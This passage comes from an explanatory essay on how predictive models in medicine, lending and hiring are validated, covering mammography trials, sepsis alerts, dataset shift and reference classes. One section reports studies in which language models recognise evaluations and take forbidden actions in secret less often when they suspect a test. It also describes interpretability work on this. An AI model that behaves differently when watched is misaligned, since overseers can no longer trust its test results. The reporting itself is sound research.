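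Screening with AI found 29% more cancers. That alone would not show a benefit, because some cancers grow too slowly to ever cause harm. The trial's main endpoint was instead the rate of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a screening that found nothing and before the next one is due. These cancers tend to be aggressive and include those that screening missed. Counting them took two years of follow-up.

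*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The ratio of the two rates is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 0.65 to 1.18. The trial was designed to show *non-inferiority*, meaning that the new procedure is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. That margin was 20%, and the upper end of the interval is an 18% increase, so the procedure passed narrowly.

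The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, since luck could easily explain the difference between 82 cases with AI and 93 without. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases", which matches the counts but suggests more than the statistics support. A "no worse" result is still valuable, because the new procedure cut the radiologists' reading work by 44% without increasing false alarms.

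The trial also found that screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Together with the number of interval cancers, these percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76. If all 76 would otherwise have been diagnosed within two years, the AI group should have had about 76 fewer interval cancers, but it had only 11 fewer. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have been diagnosed later or not at all. Finding a slow-growing cancer early may still save a life, but the trial did not measure deaths.

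A radiologist read every mammogram in both groups, so the result is not evidence about software that reads mammograms without a radiologist. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) argues more generally that a trial of AI-assisted diagnosis is evidence about the combination of model, clinicians and workflow that the researchers tested. Clinicians may have corrected the model's mistakes or obtained information that it lacked. The mammogram result also may not apply in the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to eliminate.

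A model that does well alone can do badly when people use it. Mukundan and colleagues describe an experiment by Bean and colleagues in which 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios. Language models did well on the scenarios by themselves, but people who used them identified the relevant conditions less accurately than people who used their normal sources of information. Some users left out details that the model needed, and some did not follow its good advice.

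MASAI is good evidence that a developer can validate an opaque algorithm for a particular use. It is close to the kind of trial London asks for, and nobody had to explain how the software scores an image. Few algorithms have gone through similar testing.

### When the system or its surroundings change

A drug company can't alter a drug's molecule without seeking a new approval, and aircraft makers change their designs slowly, but a software company can replace a model overnight. Even an unchanged model can become less accurate when the people or records it is used on change, a problem researchers call *dataset shift*.

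Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. Hundreds of American hospitals used it to warn staff about sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs and often kills. The University of Michigan's hospital turned the model off in April 2020. As Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, COVID-19 had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, and the model was raising false alerts.

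When COVID-19 began, daily sepsis alerts at 24 U.S. hospitals rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%, according to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. That is about 2.2 times as many alerts per patient (1.43 ÷ 0.65). Some of the additional alerts may have been correct, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker.

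Many causes of dataset shift are harder to notice than a pandemic. Finlayson and colleagues list several, such as a hospital adopting a more sensitive blood test, switching to new diagnostic codes, or updating its records software in a way that changes the definition of an entry. The model's formula stays the same in each case, but its inputs no longer mean what they did when the developer tested it.

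Regulators have begun to deal with changes that companies make on purpose. Since December 2024, FDA guidance has let the maker of an AI-based medical device seek advance approval for specified updates, along with the tests it will run on each one. This sensibly avoids a new application for every update, but makers can't anticipate a new disease or a hospital's new blood test. Hospitals can detect the effects of such changes on the model only by continuing to compare its predictions with what happens to patients.

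### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

Developers usually test a model on patient records they set aside at random before training. This measures how well the model performs on new patients from the same source, who may differ from patients elsewhere.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a neural network to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American hospitals, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured its performance by the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The network's AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

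The reason seems to be that the network had partly learned to recognise the hospital. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1% of those from NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861. A second network, trained to identify the hospital from the images, was right more than 99.9% of the time for these two, helped by the metal markers that technicians use to show left and right.

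Zech and colleagues tested this explanation by building sets of training images that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. When 5% of the images from each hospital showed pneumonia, the network scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on new images from those hospitals but only 0.641 on the Indiana images. The network that did better on images from its own hospitals was therefore worse at finding pneumonia elsewhere. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the network was using the hospital as a clue.

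Models trained at one hospital don't always do worse at another. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two models on NIH images and tested them on images from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi. One model's average AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford. But it rose from 0.829 to 0.893 on the findings they could test in Hanoi, probably because doctors there had labelled the images more carefully.

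The cut-off scores carried over much less well. At the cut-off the researchers had chosen using NIH images, the model detected 42% of the NIH cases of oedema, or fluid in the lungs, but fewer than 1% of the cases at Stanford. The AUC did not show this problem because the model still ranked the Stanford patients well. A bank that uses a loan model in a new region could have the same problem, since it approves or refuses loans according to a cut-off.

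Doctors expect a drug that worked in New York to work in Indiana because the patients' bodies function in much the same way. Nobody had an equally good reason to expect the X-ray network's results to carry over, because nobody knew which features of the images it was using. Testing the network at every new hospital can make up for this ignorance, but the developer then needs many local tests, whereas a drug company might need only one or two trials.

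### When the measured outcome is the wrong one

Mukundan and colleagues divide the evidence for a model into three parts. A model has *construct validity* if it measures what its users say it measures. The evidence has *internal validity* if it supports the relationship that the users claim to have found in the setting they studied, and *external validity* if that relationship also holds in other settings. Doctors also need external validity when they apply a drug trial's result to other patients. The X-ray network lacked external validity, but a model can be accurate in every setting and still lack construct validity.

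American health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose which patients with complex needs should get extra help. It predicted the cost of each patient's care and treated high cost as a sign of poor health. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Because Black patients had less access to care, health systems spent less on them. With the disparity corrected, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those who got extra help, up from 17.7%.

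Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one lives far from a clinic and costs $3,000 a year, while the other costs $6,000. A model that predicts both costs exactly will rank the second patient first, and more data on costs would not change this ranking. The abstract of *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* notes that cost looked like an effective substitute for health by some measures of accuracy. The researchers found the problem by comparing the scores with signs of illness. They then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which removed 84% of the measured disparity.

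The Epic Sepsis Model had a similar flaw. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but University of Michigan researchers measured 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays. Their paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), reports that the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%). It raised alerts for 6,971 patients, of whom only about 12% had sepsis. Most of the sepsis patients it caught had already received timely antibiotics; only 183 had not.

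Epic and the researchers had measured different outcomes. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from hospital bills and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis, which would improve the AUC without helping the doctor. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition of sepsis was imprecise and not the one that mattered to patients.

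Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it did better than the first version at every site. But the cut-off at which it caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 on a scale of 100, so one hospital's cut-off could be badly wrong for another. At those cut-offs, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

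The improvement supports the case for outside testing, but hospitals have been slow to act on such tests. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's prediction models, not only the one for sepsis, generally had lower and more variable AUCs in outside studies than in the company's own.

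### Job retention and diligence

In the cost and sepsis cases, researchers could compare the model with a better measure. An employer judging an applicant's character may not have one. Mukundan and colleagues imagine a company whose model predicts whether an applicant would stay in the job for a year. The predictions are accurate for past employees. Managers treat a low score as a sign of poor diligence, and the company proposes to reject low scorers automatically.

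People leave jobs for many reasons, including bad managers and better offers, so a prediction that someone will leave isn't a measurement of diligence. Mukundan and colleagues show why more data of the same kind would not help. Let *o* stand for everything the company records, including who left, and *z* for diligence, which it doesn't record. Any theory that connects the two has the form

p(o, z) = p(o) × q(z | o)

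Here p(o) is how often each record occurs, and q(z | o) is the probability that a person with that record has a given level of diligence. For any record, the values of q add up to 1, so summing the right-hand side over every level of diligence gives p(o), whatever the theory. Suppose one manager thinks 90% of people who leave early are lazy and another thinks 10% are. Both theories fit the company's records perfectly and would fit a million more equally well. To choose between them, the company needs a different kind of evidence, such as a separate measure of diligence that it has good reason to trust.

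The company is claiming that the applicant will probably leave, that she lacks diligence, and that rejecting people like her will improve recruitment. The model's accuracy supports only the first claim, and even that evidence comes only from people the company chose to hire. Mukundan and colleagues would require the company to withdraw the claim about diligence and to stop rejecting people automatically until it had evidence that doing so was justified. This seems right, and the company could still use the retention forecast to identify jobs with poor working conditions.

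Construct validity is sometimes much easier to establish. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of software that detects diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the retina. The damage is visible in photographs of the eye, so specialists can check the software's answers against the same photographs. Loan repayment is also fairly easy to define and record. A bank faces the same difficulty as the employer only if it treats a low score as evidence that the applicant is irresponsible.

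### Asthma and pneumonia

In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate. Another model, trained on the same data, consisted of rules that people could read, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying. Patients with asthma had in fact died less often, because doctors knew they were at high risk and often sent them straight to intensive care. The team decided not to use the network, because it might have learned the same pattern and others that nobody had noticed. The computer scientist Rich Caruana, who had worked on the network, described the case with colleagues in 2015.

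Mukundan and colleagues give a standard formula for what happens when a statistical model leaves out a relevant factor:

b₁ = β₁ + β₂ × Cov(X₁, X₂) / Var(X₁)

Here, X₁ is whether a patient has asthma and X₂ is whether the patient gets intensive care. β₁ and β₂ are their separate effects on the risk of death, and b₁ is the apparent effect of asthma when the model leaves out treatment. Because X₁ is a yes-or-no factor, the fraction is the share of patients with asthma who get intensive care minus the share of other patients who do. Suppose asthma raises the risk of death by 5 percentage points when treatment is the same, and intensive care lowers it by 10. If 90% of patients with asthma get intensive care and 10% of the others do, the apparent effect is 5 − 10 × (0.9 − 0.1) = −3, so asthma seems to lower the risk by 3 points.

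Testing the network on more records from the same hospitals would not have revealed the danger, because doctors had treated those patients the same way. The prediction was accurate for patients who got the usual care. A hospital that used it to send people with asthma home would have removed the care that made the prediction true.

London replies that the problem was the proposed use of the network, not its opacity. The developers had tested how well it predicted deaths under existing treatment, but the hospital needed to know which patients would be safe with less treatment. An interpretable model would have been equally unsuitable for that decision.

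London is right about what made the proposed use dangerous. A randomised trial comparing patients whose doctors did and didn't follow the network would probably have found the problem, but only after some patients with asthma had been harmed. The researchers found it earlier and with less effort by reading a rule. A doctor could also have told them about asthma, but only if they had thought to ask. When Caruana and colleagues built a more accurate interpretable model for the same task, they found similar patterns for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Opacity would have made the error harder to find before anyone relied on the network, although it didn't cause the error.

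### Failures that nobody counts

The MASAI researchers could count missed cancers because a dangerous cancer usually grows until a doctor finds it. Other mistakes go undetected, particularly when a prediction determines whether anyone will see the outcome.

Suppose a bank's model accepts 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 570 of them repay. The bank sees 30 mistakes and concludes that its model is right 95% of the time. If 300 of the 400 rejected applicants would also have repaid, the model has made another 300 mistakes that the bank will never see. Its true accuracy is 67%, because it was right about 570 of the people it accepted and 100 of those it rejected. Employers have the same problem, since they learn how well people perform only if they hire them.

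The bank could find out by lending to a random sample of the people its model would reject. Some of these loans would go bad, but without such an experiment the bank has little basis for claiming that its model is accurate for all applicants. Drug companies have less of this problem because investigators in a trial also follow the patients who didn't get the drug.

Even in a hospital, where staff watch patients closely, a model's failures can be hard to count. Wong, Currey and colleagues identified sepsis partly by whether doctors had ordered laboratory cultures and antibiotics. If the doctors and the model both missed a patient's sepsis and nobody treated it, the study would not have counted the failure. An alert could also have led a doctor to order those tests and drugs for a patient without sepsis, making a false alarm look like a success. The researchers found no change in recorded sepsis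 rates after the hospitals introduced the new version of the model, which suggests that this effect was small.

Sepsis is common and often fatal, so a doctor whose patient died of it would have had little reason to suspect the software, just as earlier doctors had little reason to suspect rofecoxib.

### Systems that behave differently in tests

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests. During an official test, a car runs on rollers and follows a fixed pattern of speeds. The software monitored signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. When these signs matched a test, it turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide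 had the software.

Volkswagen's diesel cars would have kept passing official emissions tests, however many were run, because their software detected the tests and reduced emissions during them. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University attached measuring equipment to cars, drove them on ordinary roads and found that the Volkswagens emitted far more than they had in the official tests.

A typical loan model can't behave differently in a test unless a programmer gives it a way to detect one, because the tester can enter the same numbers a real applicant would. Language models, which produce text in response to text, are harder to test because an artificial scenario often contains clues that it is artificial. A test of honesty, for example, may involve an unlikely story in which a model finds secret information and an easy opportunity to misuse it.

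Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. The best model they tested, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations, as Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*.

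In 2025, OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research found evidence that some models behave differently when they recognise a test. The models were less likely to take forbidden actions in secret when their written reasoning mentioned that the situation might be a test. Volkswagen's engineers had programmed its cars to cheat, whereas nobody had programmed these models to do so. But the lack of intent makes little difference to someone trying to estimate how a system will behave in use.

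Suppose a developer runs 300 tests for a dangerous behaviour and never sees it. By the rule of three, the rate of that behaviour is below about 1%. If the model recognised 240 of the tests and always behaves well when it recognises one, only the other 60 provide evidence about ordinary use. The upper bound is then 3/60, or 5%. If the model recognised all 300, the tests provide no bound. The developer usually doesn't know how many tests the model recognised, so can't tell which bound applies.

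Developers can make tests harder for a model to recognise by building them from real conversations, or they can monitor the model in use, as the West Virginia researchers did when they tested the cars on the road. Monitoring gives more convincing evidence but exposes people to the model before the developer has finished testing it.

### Whether looking inside a model helps

After the Volkswagen scandal, computer scientists found the test-detecting instructions in the program that controlled the engines. A neural network has no such list of instructions to read, so researchers in *interpretability* try to work out what it is doing from its internal activity, the numbers it calculates between input and output.

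Examining a model's internal workings can provide evidence that ordinary tests can't. In 2025 Anthropic found patterns of activity in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were associated with recognising a test. When researchers suppressed some of these patterns, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. This suggests that its good behaviour had depended partly on recognising the tests, and it helped Anthropic judge how much to rely on their results. However, suppressing a pattern can also disturb other parts of a network, so the experiment doesn't precisely measure how the model behaves in ordinary use.

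Simpler methods have also helped developers find faults. Zech and colleagues produced heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an X-ray that most influenced a network's output, and noticed that the network for identifying hospitals was using the metal markers. Heatmaps are much less useful for deciding whether to believe a particular result. When Chapagai and colleagues compared heatmaps with radiologists' judgements, the brightest point fell in the right area for at most 57.5% of findings, while the radiologists' marks did so for 88.8%.

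Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether heatmaps could be used to warn doctors about a model's individual mistakes. They added a measure of how far each heatmap concentrated on the chest to a method that predicted errors from the model's confidence (how far its score was from the cut-off) and the stability of its output. This never raised the AUC for detecting errors by more than about 0.01, and it made detection worse for one of the models in Hanoi. Confidence was more useful, though only moderately. In Hanoi, 57% of that model's positive findings were wrong. Keeping only the more confident half reduced this to 42%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated heatmaps reduced it to 50%.

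Rozario and Čevora also point out that explanation methods often disagree about the same output, and that developers tend to choose between them by personal preference. They accept that such methods can help developers find faults in a model, but they object to offering them to users as a reason for trust. The evidence from X-rays supports this distinction, but not their stronger claim that testing is the only way to establish trust, since researchers discovered the problems with the asthma rule and the metal markers by looking at what a model had learned.

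More advanced methods still explain only part of what happens in a large network. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers have found it difficult to fully explain a model's mechanisms, and are now concentrating on safety work that could be useful within 18 months. They have had more success in translating internal activity into text, and Anthropic uses monitors based on such methods, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A developer who finds signs inside a model that it recognises when it is being tested therefore has good reason to distrust its test results, but the absence of such signs is only weak evidence that the results will hold outside testing.

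## Applying a population figure to one person

Suppose a bank has tested its loan model thoroughly and found that it predicts correctly for 90% of applicants. The model predicts that one applicant will default, and she asks how likely that prediction is to be correct. The 90% figure is an average over all applicants, so it may not be the right answer for her. The argument that proven performance is enough relies on applying that figure to her, because its last premise is that evidence about a population is good enough for each person in the population.

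But the 90% may combine very different figures. Suppose the bank tested the model on 900 employees and 100 freelancers, and its predictions were correct for 95% of the employees and 45% of the freelancers. That makes 855 + 45 = 900 correct predictions out of 1,000, or 90%. If the applicant is a freelancer, the same test suggests that the model is slightly less accurate for her than a coin toss. The bank's testing was sound, but the 90% describes a group made up mostly of employees.

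An overall accuracy figure can also combine different kinds of prediction. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. The best model based on population registers identified 64% of the people who had a child and 91% of those who didn't. Since 15% had one, the model was right about roughly 87% of people. But of the people it predicted would have a child, only 55% did. Likewise, the loan applicant should ask what share of the people predicted to default did so. The bank can find this out only if it lent to some of them anyway.

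### The reference class problem

A *reference class* is the group whose frequencies are used to give one person a probability. The applicant belongs to the class of all applicants, but also to the classes of freelancers, nurses, tenants and mothers of two. John Venn pointed out in 1866 that any person belongs to indefinitely many classes. Frequencies usually differ between these classes, and the *reference class problem* is deciding which class to use. The generality problem for reliable processes is much the same.

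The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. This is sensible, but it doesn't always give an answer. Suppose the bank's test included eight freelance nurses, and the model was right about five of them. That is 63%, but with so few people the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 91%. For all 1,000 applicants, the plausible range is only 88% to 92%. The narrower class resembles the applicant more closely, but the bank knows much less about it. If the bank uses larger classes instead, it may find that the model is right about 45% of freelancers and 97% of nurses. Neither class contains the other, so Reichenbach's advice doesn't determine which one to use.

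*The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that this problem affects the other main theories of probability as well as the one that defines probability as a frequency. Someone who thinks of a probability as a reasonable degree of belief, for example, still has to decide which facts about the applicant should determine that belief. Hájek's solution is to treat conditional probabilities as basic. The probability that the model is right is 90% given that she is an applicant, and 45% given that she is a freelancer. These figures don't contradict each other, because they are conditional on different facts about her.

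This removes the puzzle about which figure is her true probability, but the bank still has to choose one to act on. In *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, Devanesan (2023) raises a similar objection to the philosopher Jonathan Fuller's proposal that doctors treat probabilities as degrees of belief about individual patients. Devanesan thinks the proposal doesn't resolve the real difficulty of deciding which objective considerations a doctor's belief should depend on.

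### What an individual risk could be

In 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie wrote that she carried a faulty gene and that her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%, "although the risk is different in the case of each woman". The statistician Philip Dawid traces the number to the website of a genetic testing company, which listed a risk of up to 87% for people with a mutation in either of two genes. It seems that the top of a range for a large group was given to one woman as her own risk.

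Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, calls the frequency among people who share some chosen traits an *individualized* risk. He thinks such figures are very useful, but doubts that they measure anyone's *individual* risk, because the traits would have to include everything relevant about the person. He sees little evidence that the frequency would settle at a stable value as researchers took more traits into account. Such evidence would be hard to collect, since the matching group shrinks until only one person is left.

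Even a simple case can have several reasonable answers. Dawid imagines a student, Karl, who is about to take a statistics exam. Suppose Karl fails 10% of his exams, and 40% of students fail statistics. Both rates apply, because this is one of Karl's exams and also a statistics exam. A good estimate of his chance of failing should use both his ability and the exam's difficulty, but it isn't obvious how to combine them.

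Dawid also tries the reverse, starting with a forecast for each person and testing the forecasts against what happens. Forecasts are *calibrated* if the events given a probability of 30% happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Suppose the bank states how confident it is in each of its model's predictions. It is calibrated if it says 90% every time, because 90% of the predictions are right, but also if it says 95% for employees and 45% for freelancers. The bank could therefore give the freelancer either 90% or 45% and still pass the test.

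A stricter test checks the forecasts within smaller groups. The bank that always says 90% fails this test badly among freelancers. The strictest version checks every group that someone could pick out using the forecaster's information. Dawid shows that if two forecasters use the same information and both pass all these checks, their forecasts must converge as the number of cases grows without limit.

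This result doesn't give the applicant a definite figure. Two forecasters could disagree about any finite number of people and still both pass, because the checks concern long-run results. A forecaster with more information could also pass with different figures. No forecasting method is guaranteed to pass in every possible future.

*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) objects to some people's claim that a score "means the same" for everyone if it is calibrated within each racial group. According to the paper, this claim treats a fact about a group as a fact about each member, without an argument for doing so. A Black applicant with a score of 70% may belong to a group in which 70% of people with that score repay, but she also belongs to other groups in which a different share repays.

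Dawid concludes that objective individual risks don't exist, but he doesn't want people to stop forecasting for individuals. If he had to assess whether a prisoner called Cain would commit a violent act on parole, he would consider everything he knew about Cain and other prisoners and state the odds at which he would bet. Other people could then compare his past forecasts with what happened, and if he had done well, they could have limited confidence in this one. He might ignore some details about Cain, because forecasts based on a few simple characteristics are easier to keep calibrated.

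This standard seems right for the bank too. The bank can say that 45% is its best estimate from the stated information and that its estimates have held up in tests, but not that 45% is the applicant's own probability.

### Who benefits from a drug that works on average

A drug's average effect in a population can also differ from its effect on one person. Suppose that in a very large randomised trial 60% of patients recover with a drug and 50% recover without it. This result is compatible with the drug helping 50% of patients and harming 40%, as well as with the more natural interpretation that it helps 10% and does nothing for the rest.

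To see why, assume for the moment that each patient would definitely recover or definitely not recover under each option. There are then four types of patient. Let *a* be the percentage who recover either way, *b* the percentage who recover only with the drug, *h* the percentage who recover only without it, and *n* the percentage who don't recover either way. The drug helps the patients in *b* and harms those in *h*. The trial shows that

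a + b = 60

a + h = 50

Subtracting the second line from the first gives b − h = 10, so the drug helps 10 percentage points more patients than it harms. Nothing in the results fixes *h* itself. It can't be below 0, and since the four percentages add up to 100, n = 40 − h, so *h* can't be above 40. The share of patients helped, *b*, is therefore between 10% and 50%. These are the two extremes:

| Type of patient | Fewest harmed | Most harmed |
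|---|---|---|
| Recovers either way | 50% | 10% |
| Recovers only with the drug | 10% | 50% |
| Recovers only without the drug | 0% | 40% |
| Doesn't recover either way | 40% | 0% |

Kallus (2022) proves in *What's the Harm?* the general rule that the share harmed can be as large as the recovery rate without treatment or the failure rate with treatment, whichever is smaller. In the example these are 50% and 40%, so the share harmed could be as large as 40%. Enrolling more patients would not narrow the range, because no patient in such a trial is both treated and left untreated.

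Information about the patients can narrow this range. Suppose half of them are under 60, and 90% of this younger half recover with the drug and 60% without it. Among the older half, 30% recover with the drug and 40% without it. The overall rates are still 60% and 50%. But the drug can have harmed at most 10% of the younger patients, since only 10% failed to recover on it. It harmed between 10% and 40% of the older patients, and therefore between 5% and 25% of all patients.

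*Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) notes that the true share reaches these limits only in extreme circumstances. The drug could harm 40% of patients only if everyone who failed to recover on it would have recovered without it.

In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, the statisticians Dawid and Senn (2023) argue that doctors should ignore the share of patients harmed. If a doctor knows nothing that distinguishes a patient from the others in the trial, the drug raises the patient's chance of recovery from 50% to 60%, so the doctor should prescribe it. Any other rule based on the same information would lead to fewer recoveries. They call the attempt to weigh each patient's probability of benefit against the probability of harm "dangerously misguided".

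Dawid and Senn also question whether there is a fact about what would have happened to a patient under the other option. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) explores what follows if outcomes depend partly on chance. Suppose every patient has a 50% chance of recovery without the drug and a 60% chance with it, and that chance operates independently in the two cases. The probability that the drug harms a patient, meaning that they would recover without it but not with it, is then 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. Yet the drug improves every patient's chances, so a positive probability of harm doesn't show that a doctor should have withheld the drug from anyone.

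Dawid and Senn are right about what the doctor should prescribe today, but the share of patients the drug harms still matters to researchers deciding what to study next. If the drug harms nobody, even a perfect test for choosing patients could not raise the recovery rate above 60%. If it harms 40%, such a test would let everyone recover, because doctors could withhold the drug from those patients.

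### Repeated trials in one patient

If a drug's effects wear off, a single patient can compare it with a placebo in an *n-of-1 trial*. The patient takes the drug in some periods and the placebo in others, in random order, without knowing which is which. Doctors often make the mistake of calling patients who improve during an ordinary trial "responders". *Response heterogeneity* points out that a patient with a fluctuating illness may have improved for other reasons. Several periods on and off the drug help to separate its effect from such fluctuations.

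Statins reduce the risk of heart attacks, but many people stop taking them after developing muscle pain. Large trials have shown that serious muscle damage from statins is rare. As *Why Do I Get Side Effects?* observes, however, those results don't explain a particular patient's pain. *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial* describes a study of 60 people who had stopped taking statins because of intolerable symptoms. Over a year, each spent four months on statins, four on placebo and four without tablets. On a scale from 0 to 100, their symptoms averaged 8.0 without tablets, 15.4 on placebo and 16.3 on statins. The increase on placebo was therefore about 90% of the increase on statins. Half the participants later resumed statins. *Statin treatment and muscle symptoms*, a similar study of 200 people, found no overall difference in muscle symptoms between statin and placebo periods.

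Statins could still affect a particular patient even if the averages don't show it, and her own results could reveal the effect. If she had severe pain in all four statin months and in none of the four placebo months, the probability of that match occurring by chance would be 1 in 70, as it was for the eight patients in the earlier example of randomisation.

According to *First-in-human to proof-of-concept*, this method suits stable conditions and reversible effects, and the investigators have to allow for a drug's effects lasting into the next treatment period. A patient can therefore find out whether a statin causes her muscle pain, but not whether it will prevent a heart attack, which is the reason for taking it. For that, she has to rely on what happened to other people. The bank has a similar problem, because it can't both grant and refuse an applicant the same loan and compare the results.

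### Equally accurate models that disagree

*Predictive multiplicity* occurs when equally accurate models give the same person different predictions. Suppose a bank tests two models on the records of ten earlier borrowers. The first is wrong only about Anna, who changed jobs often but repaid her loan. The second is wrong only about Ben, who moved house often and also repaid. Both models are 90% accurate, so accuracy gives the bank no reason to prefer either. But if Anna and Ben apply again, only Ben will get a loan under the first model, and only Anna under the second.

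When two models make yes-or-no predictions, they disagree about a person only if exactly one of them is wrong. They can therefore disagree about at most 20% of people if each is wrong about 10%, and at most 60% if each is wrong about 30%. This means models can disagree about more people when the outcome is hard to predict.

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) measured how common such conflicts are. In each of eight datasets, the researchers looked for models with error rates within one percentage point of the best model's. These models gave conflicting predictions for between 4% and 53% of people, depending on the dataset. In one set of records about violent reoffending, 72.9% of African Americans and 37.2% of white people received conflicting predictions, so the choice of model affected African Americans much more. The paper also warns against explaining a single model's prediction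 as the only reasonable one, since an equally good model might support the opposite explanation.

Two models' risk scores can conflict even when their yes-or-no predictions agree. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives an artificial example in which two models classify every case the same way, but one puts a particular case's risk at 9.3% and the other at 40.0%. If a bank sets its interest rates according to risk, the difference could be expensive for the borrower.

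Aaron Roth, Alexander Tolbert and Scott Weinstein developed one response in 2022, which is to use the disagreements to improve the models. Suppose two models disagree about 500 borrowers. The first gives them an average repayment probability of 30%, and the second gives them 60%. If 50% of them repay, both models are wrong about the group, and the bank can adjust both towards 50%. It can repeat this until the models disagree about too few people to test. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, published in 2025, argues that making many predictions at once therefore eases the reference class problem, although purely statistical tools still can't solve it for one individual.

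Models that agree can also all be wrong. In the Dutch competition, Sivak and colleagues found that all five of the best register-based models missed the same 21% of people who had a child. Combining the best models didn't improve the results. When several good models disagree about an applicant, a bank learns that its prediction is fragile, but when they all agree, they may still share the same mistake.

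### The Fragile Families Challenge

The errors would matter less if better data and methods could remove most of them. The Fragile Families Challenge tested how well researchers could predict people's lives under good conditions. The data came from a study that followed children born in large American cities around 2000 and repeatedly interviewed their parents, carers and teachers. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports that 160 teams received 12,942 variables about 4,242 families, covering the years from birth to age nine. The teams tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The organisers kept back some of the outcomes to test the predictions.

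They scored the teams by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average for everyone. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists best scores of 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for whether the main carer had been laid off. An R² of 0.19 means the typical error in predicting a child's grades was only about 10% smaller than the error from guessing the average (√(1 − 0.19) = 0.9).

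A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the best entries. The variables were the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status when the child was born, and a measure of the same or a similar outcome at age nine. The teams' predictions were also closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, and all the teams had trouble with the same children.

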